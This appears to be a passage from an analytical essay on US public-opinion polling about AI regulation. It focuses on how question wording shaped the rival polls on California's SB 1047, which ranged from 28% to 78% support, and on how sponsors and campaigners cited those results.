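Pollsters with no known stake in the outcome report majorities for AI regulation in general that are as large as AIPI's or larger. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Support was eight points above the highest figure in AIPI's table. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but included no argument about red tape or government control, and this omission may have raised support.

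Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a report for AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC. That share is close to the 84% who agreed with AIPI's leading statement about losing control. AIPI could probably have dropped the assertion about serious risk and still reported a very large majority.

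The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) comes from a panel recruited by random sampling, so it avoids the main weakness of AIPI's opt-in panels. In a separate report, the center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24%, which fits AIPI's finding that the parties' voters differ little on the subject.

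Agreement between polls by advocacy groups is weaker support. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies (2025) found that 57% of Americans opposed using a defense spending bill to stop states from regulating AI, while 19% supported it. In June 2026 AIPI found that 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The 19% and 16% figures are similar, but both groups have their own positions on state AI laws.

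*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from Demand Progress, also an advocacy group, reports that 59% of 2,000 adults said people harmed by faulty or illegal AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or the companies deploying the system liable. Another 20% wanted Congress to protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, and 21% were unsure. The survey's example of such harm was AI helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. Few people want to defend that, so the wording was more slanted than AIPI's January 2026 liability question, which set out the critics' objections. Yet AIPI's question got more support for liability, 68%. The surveys covered different people and described different rules, but the comparison suggests that a more loaded question doesn't always produce a bigger majority.

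The headline findings of Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, Fox and Annenberg include no comparable figure on open-weight models. The closest result is from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), in which 80% of adults supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system. The government could use that authority to block a closed product as well as the release of a model's weights, so the figure doesn't show what people think of openness.

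The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a better method for such a complicated subject. Its 20-minute questionnaire on AI policy gave respondents background information and then arguments for and against each proposal. A pollster could combine that approach with a split sample to test AIPI's result on open release. One random group would answer the 2024 question as AIPI wrote it, a second would read concrete benefits of openness instead of the abstract ones, and a third would get an extra answer option that allowed release after independent safety tests.

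## The rival polls on California's SB 1047

### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with AI or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the final version covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one (training an existing model further). It required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The attorney general could sue a developer once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The reasonable-care standard was closer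 to negligence than to strict liability.

Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded. Wiener limited the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, but the duty of care remained. Brookings points out that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that releasing a dangerous model's weights was unreasonable. Dean Ball, the policy researcher who later worked with AIPI on a poll, opposed the bill. After the veto, he said on the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that he couldn't see how the bill was compatible with open versions of much more capable models.

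### Support from 28% to 78%

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, commissioned a national YouGov poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll from the firm Bold Decision, which found more opposition than support (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). AIPI ran three polls of its own, starting with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), and a fourth with Ball.

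| Sponsor | Dates (2024) | Sample and margin | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters, ±3.5 | Developers must test for catastrophic risks and add reasonable safeguards; no opposing case | 77% | not given |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Safety tests, liability for careless developers, arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
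| AIPI | Aug. 4–5 | 1,000 voters, ±4.9 | Arguments from both sides | 65% | 25% |
| Chamber of Commerce | Aug. 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.09 | A new agency, fines on small startups, lost jobs; no supporting case | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | Californians, ±4.2 | Same description of the bill as in July, arguments from both sides | 70% | not given |
| Economic Security Project Action | Sept. 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | Nearly the same text as in May | 78% | 12% |
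| AIPI with Ball | Sept. 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 | Audits, a state board, lawsuits, arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Sampling error can't explain the 49-point gap in support between the May poll and the Chamber's, though the polls' margins of error aren't quite comparable. Those for the Chamber's poll and David Binder Research's match the simple formula for their sample sizes, which makes no allowance for weighting, while AIPI's are wider than that formula gives. David Binder Research probably had the best sample of Californians, since it used voter records to contact people by phone, text and email, in English and Spanish, but it asked a one-sided question.

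### Comparing the wording

The Chamber's description of who would pay was misleading. Bold Decision told respondents that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions. Most people wouldn't consider a company a small startup if it can spend $100 million on training a model. In July, AIPI referred to companies that develop "advanced AI", which is vague but doesn't suggest that the bill targeted small firms.

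Bold Decision also said the fines would punish startups that didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that a new agency would determine how companies could develop AI models. The bill did include a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, at the time. But developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans, so the Chamber's wording exaggerated the state's control. AIPI left the agency out of its main July question, which probably raised support for the bill a little. When it asked about the agency separately, 53% were in favor and 13% opposed, compared with 74% and 5% for requiring safety measures.

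AIPI told respondents in July that developers would be liable if they "did not take appropriate precautions" and their models caused catastrophic harm. That rule is easy to support because it spares careful companies. This description was also narrower than the bill, which then let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener removed that power in August, so the description was more accurate when AIPI used it again late that month. The Chamber's question mentioned neither catastrophic harm nor precautions, and respondents could not have learned from it that the bill was about safety.

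AIPI gave both sides' arguments, with 47 words for supporters and 55 for opponents. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. AIPI also had opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", an insult that gave no reason to oppose the bill and may have made the opponents' case less appealing. Even so, the question included the concerns of respondents who cared about startups or jobs.

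Bold Decision gave only the argument that burdensome regulation could drive away investment and jobs. Its previous question had prepared respondents for that argument by telling them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asking how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty percent called this very or somewhat important before respondents read that SB 1047 might send the industry elsewhere.

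Rosenblatt wrote in the summary that likely voters "express great concern" that such legislation could hamper innovation and hurt jobs. None of the published questions asked whether voters had that concern. Bold Decision introduced it in the wording of the questions.

The May poll was slanted the other way, in favor of the bill. David Binder Research named a financial collapse, a power-grid shutdown and biological weapons as possible disasters, and said companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" against them. It didn't mention costs, the new agency or open-source developers. Support rose from 77% to 82% after respondents read more about the bill's main provisions, but this doesn't show how much support would remain after they read an opposing argument.

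### How the sponsors defended their questions

Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but the question omitted the spending threshold that determined who could face them. Wiener said the Chamber had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The claim about companies leaving California is more defensible than the one about startups, because Bold Decision attributed it to "some" people but stated the startup claim as fact.

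A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that AIPI's question was much fairer because AIPI had at least tried to balance the arguments, even if people could dispute which ones it chose. AIPI said the questions it wrote with Ball were balanced and accurately presented both sides' views.

Teri Olle, who directed one of the bill's co-sponsors, noted that even with the Chamber's wording, most respondents did not oppose the bill. But 26% chose "neutral", so the lack of majority opposition doesn't mean that a majority supported it.

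### Did support grow over the summer?

Support for the bill in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August. The combined margin of error is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points, so chance could explain the six-point rise. Opposition rose by five points, so the bill's lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40. The largest change was in the share taking neither side, which fell from 22% to 10%.

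Answers to other questions changed more. Support for holding developers liable for catastrophic harm rose from 70% to 80%, and the share who agreed most with the supporters' arguments rose from 57% to 70%. These changes are too large to be due to chance. News about the bill may have persuaded people, but a group of respondents less inclined to answer "not sure" could have produced a similar pattern.

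Support reached 70% in late August, 11 points above July's figure and a larger difference than chance would usually produce. It then fell to 62% in the September poll with Ball, which used different wording. These polls therefore don't establish a lasting rise.

### The poll AIPI wrote with an opponent

Colson and Ball's first question covered much of what AIPI had left out in July. They told respondents that developers would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance, and that the bill would create a state board and let the attorney general sue. They also explained open-source developers' objection that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open models, which opponents consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. They said supporters cited cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents still supported the bill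 by 62% to 25%, with majorities in both parties.

This is the strongest evidence in the dispute. Ball, an informed opponent of the bill, helped choose the words, yet support was three points higher than under AIPI's July wording. If AIPI's majority had depended on hiding the case against the bill, support should have fallen sharply when he helped write that case.

The question was imperfect because it included the bill's official name, which contains the phrase "Safe and Secure Innovation", and put the supporters' argument last. Ball's involvement also doesn't show that the sample, which AIPI drew from online panels, was sound. And because the poll didn't split the sample to test different wordings, it can't show how much the wording affected the answers.

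Support was lower in two later questions from the AI Policy Institute. In the first, it asked respondents which side's arguments they agreed with more. The opponents' arguments included the points that legislation should address current harms and that long-term risks are a national matter. In the second, it named prominent supporters and critics and gave further arguments from each side.

| What respondents considered | For the bill | Against | Rest | Democrats for | Republicans for |
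|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill and a short case from each side | 62% | 25% | 13% | 68% | 53% |
| Fuller arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | 61% | 46% |
| Named supporters and critics, with their arguments | 48% | 33% | 19% | 50% | 47% |

The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 15. Some of the drop may come from the change in the question, since a person can support a bill without finding its supporters' arguments more convincing. Party loyalty probably mattered too, since Democratic support fell by 11 points when AIPI named the bill's supporters and critics, while Republican support hardly changed. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House Speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, and the supporters included Elon Musk.

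AIPI's headline, that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, comes from the first question; the ratio was about 1.5 in the last. The first result is a better guide to how Californians respond to a short, reasonably fair description, while the last may be closer to what would happen in a public campaign, where voters hear who is on each side.

The poll also addressed the disagreement behind the fight over open models, with 54% more concerned about bad actors using AI and 31% more concerned about concentrated power in large technology companies and closed models. This supports AIPI's view of which danger voters take more seriously, but someone can worry more about bad actors and still think releasing a particular model is worth the risk. The 31% is about twice the 15% who supported open sourcing powerful models in AIPI's national survey in May, so concern about concentrated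 power may be more common than support for open release.

Wording also affected answers about which government should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, while 34% wanted only federal regulation. A voter who preferred a national law but wanted a state law if Congress did nothing could give the more popular answer in both polls.

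AIPI's release includes no comment from Ball on the results, and he didn't mention the poll when he discussed the veto with Rozenshtein and colleagues. On the podcast, he objected that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for rapidly advancing models, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster. The first question included neither objection. AIPI and Ball included the critics' complaint about vague language only later, alongside the list of names. Support might have been lower if respondents had read that complaint first, though legal ambiguity is harder to explain in a sentence than the danger of a biological weapon.

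### How campaigners used the polls

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, promoted AIPI's July results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the data confirmed that opponents' efforts to discredit such measures had had little impact. One poll can't show that without an earlier result for comparison. The May poll used a different question, and its higher figure could just as easily suggest that the opponents were succeeding.

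Campaigners also emphasized support among technology workers in the July sample. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64% of them supported the bill, compared with 59% of all respondents. Scott Wiener's office later said that tech workers were even more likely than the public to support it. But the five-point difference is smaller than the margin of error for the full sample, and the margin for tech workers alone must have been larger. The poll does support the weaker claim that most tech workers favored the bill.

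In August, after the AI company Anthropic told Wiener that it couldn't support the bill without changes, AIPI used polling to oppose specific amendments. It reported that 69% of voters wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's proposal to impose liability only after a catastrophe. Voters also favored keeping the Frontier Model Division, by 56% to 16%, and opposed letting companies redact their published safety plans, by 51% to 25%.

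Wiener nevertheless moved towards Anthropic on all three points. He barred the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent, replaced the division with a smaller board, and let companies publish redacted plans. AIPI had asked about these provisions directly, so the changes are fairly good evidence that its poll didn't determine the bill's details.

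The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter just before the Assembly voted on August 28. It did not publish the full results until later that day, The American Prospect reported. Politico also told readers that other polls had produced very different results, including AIPI's, which found 70% support. The Assembly passed the bill by a wide margin, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day.

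Supporters then turned to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until September 30 to decide. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that an "overwhelming 80%" of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign. YouGov had given respondents a description with no opposing argument, then offered only "sign it" and "reject it". When AIPI asked Californians the equivalent question in July and allowed "not sure", 52% said Newsom should sign, 14% said he should veto and 34% were unsure. The samples differed, but the lack of a "not sure" option in the YouGov poll probably explains part of the gap. The campaign page *Help spread the word!* nevertheless told influencers that "80% of Americans support" the regulation.

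Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He said he did not believe it was the best approach to protecting the public, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. He mainly objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not companies used them in risky settings. The sponsors' statement after the veto, which *sb 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes, claimed the support of "77% of California voters". They chose this higher figure from the one-sided question, although by then they could have cited the 62% from the poll with Ball.

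### Did the polls influence anyone?

Polls may have encouraged legislators to act on AI in general. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was sponsoring other AI bills in 2024, told KQED that AI was "polling at astronomical rates" and gave this as a reason to legislate. But the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 on May 21, before David Binder Research had finished interviewing for the first poll in the table. These polls can't have created that majority, though they may have helped keep it together as opposition grew.

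Newsom was under pressure from people with more direct access to him. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto the bill, Pelosi publicly opposed it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with ties to him. No public evidence shows how he weighed this pressure against the polls.

AIPI's July survey suggests one reason a politician could disregard a large majority. In it, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for their state representative if that person supported the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it wouldn't make a difference. Many people who favored SB 1047 evidently didn't care enough about it to let it affect their vote, and even those who said it would were predicting their own behavior.

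### The same charge against another pollster

The argument over leading questions continued after SB 1047. In March 2026, ITIF accused Blue Rose Research of asking people to choose between helping American workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and giving companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF objected that new technology can raise living standards broadly, so workers' and companies' interests need not conflict. It also complained that the pollster led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, rather than the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

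ITIF's most serious complaint concerned a political advertisement that Blue Rose tested. The script included the claim that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which ITIF said had no credible basis. Slanted wording isn't in itself a flaw in advertisement testing, because the pollster has to show people the advertisement's claims. But the result measures how well the message persuades, not what people thought before they saw it. Bold Decision's SB 1047 question has the same limitation. Its 46% is a reasonable measure of how many Californians would oppose the bill after hearing only the Chamber's case, but the Chamber promoted it as a measure of opposition to the bill itself.
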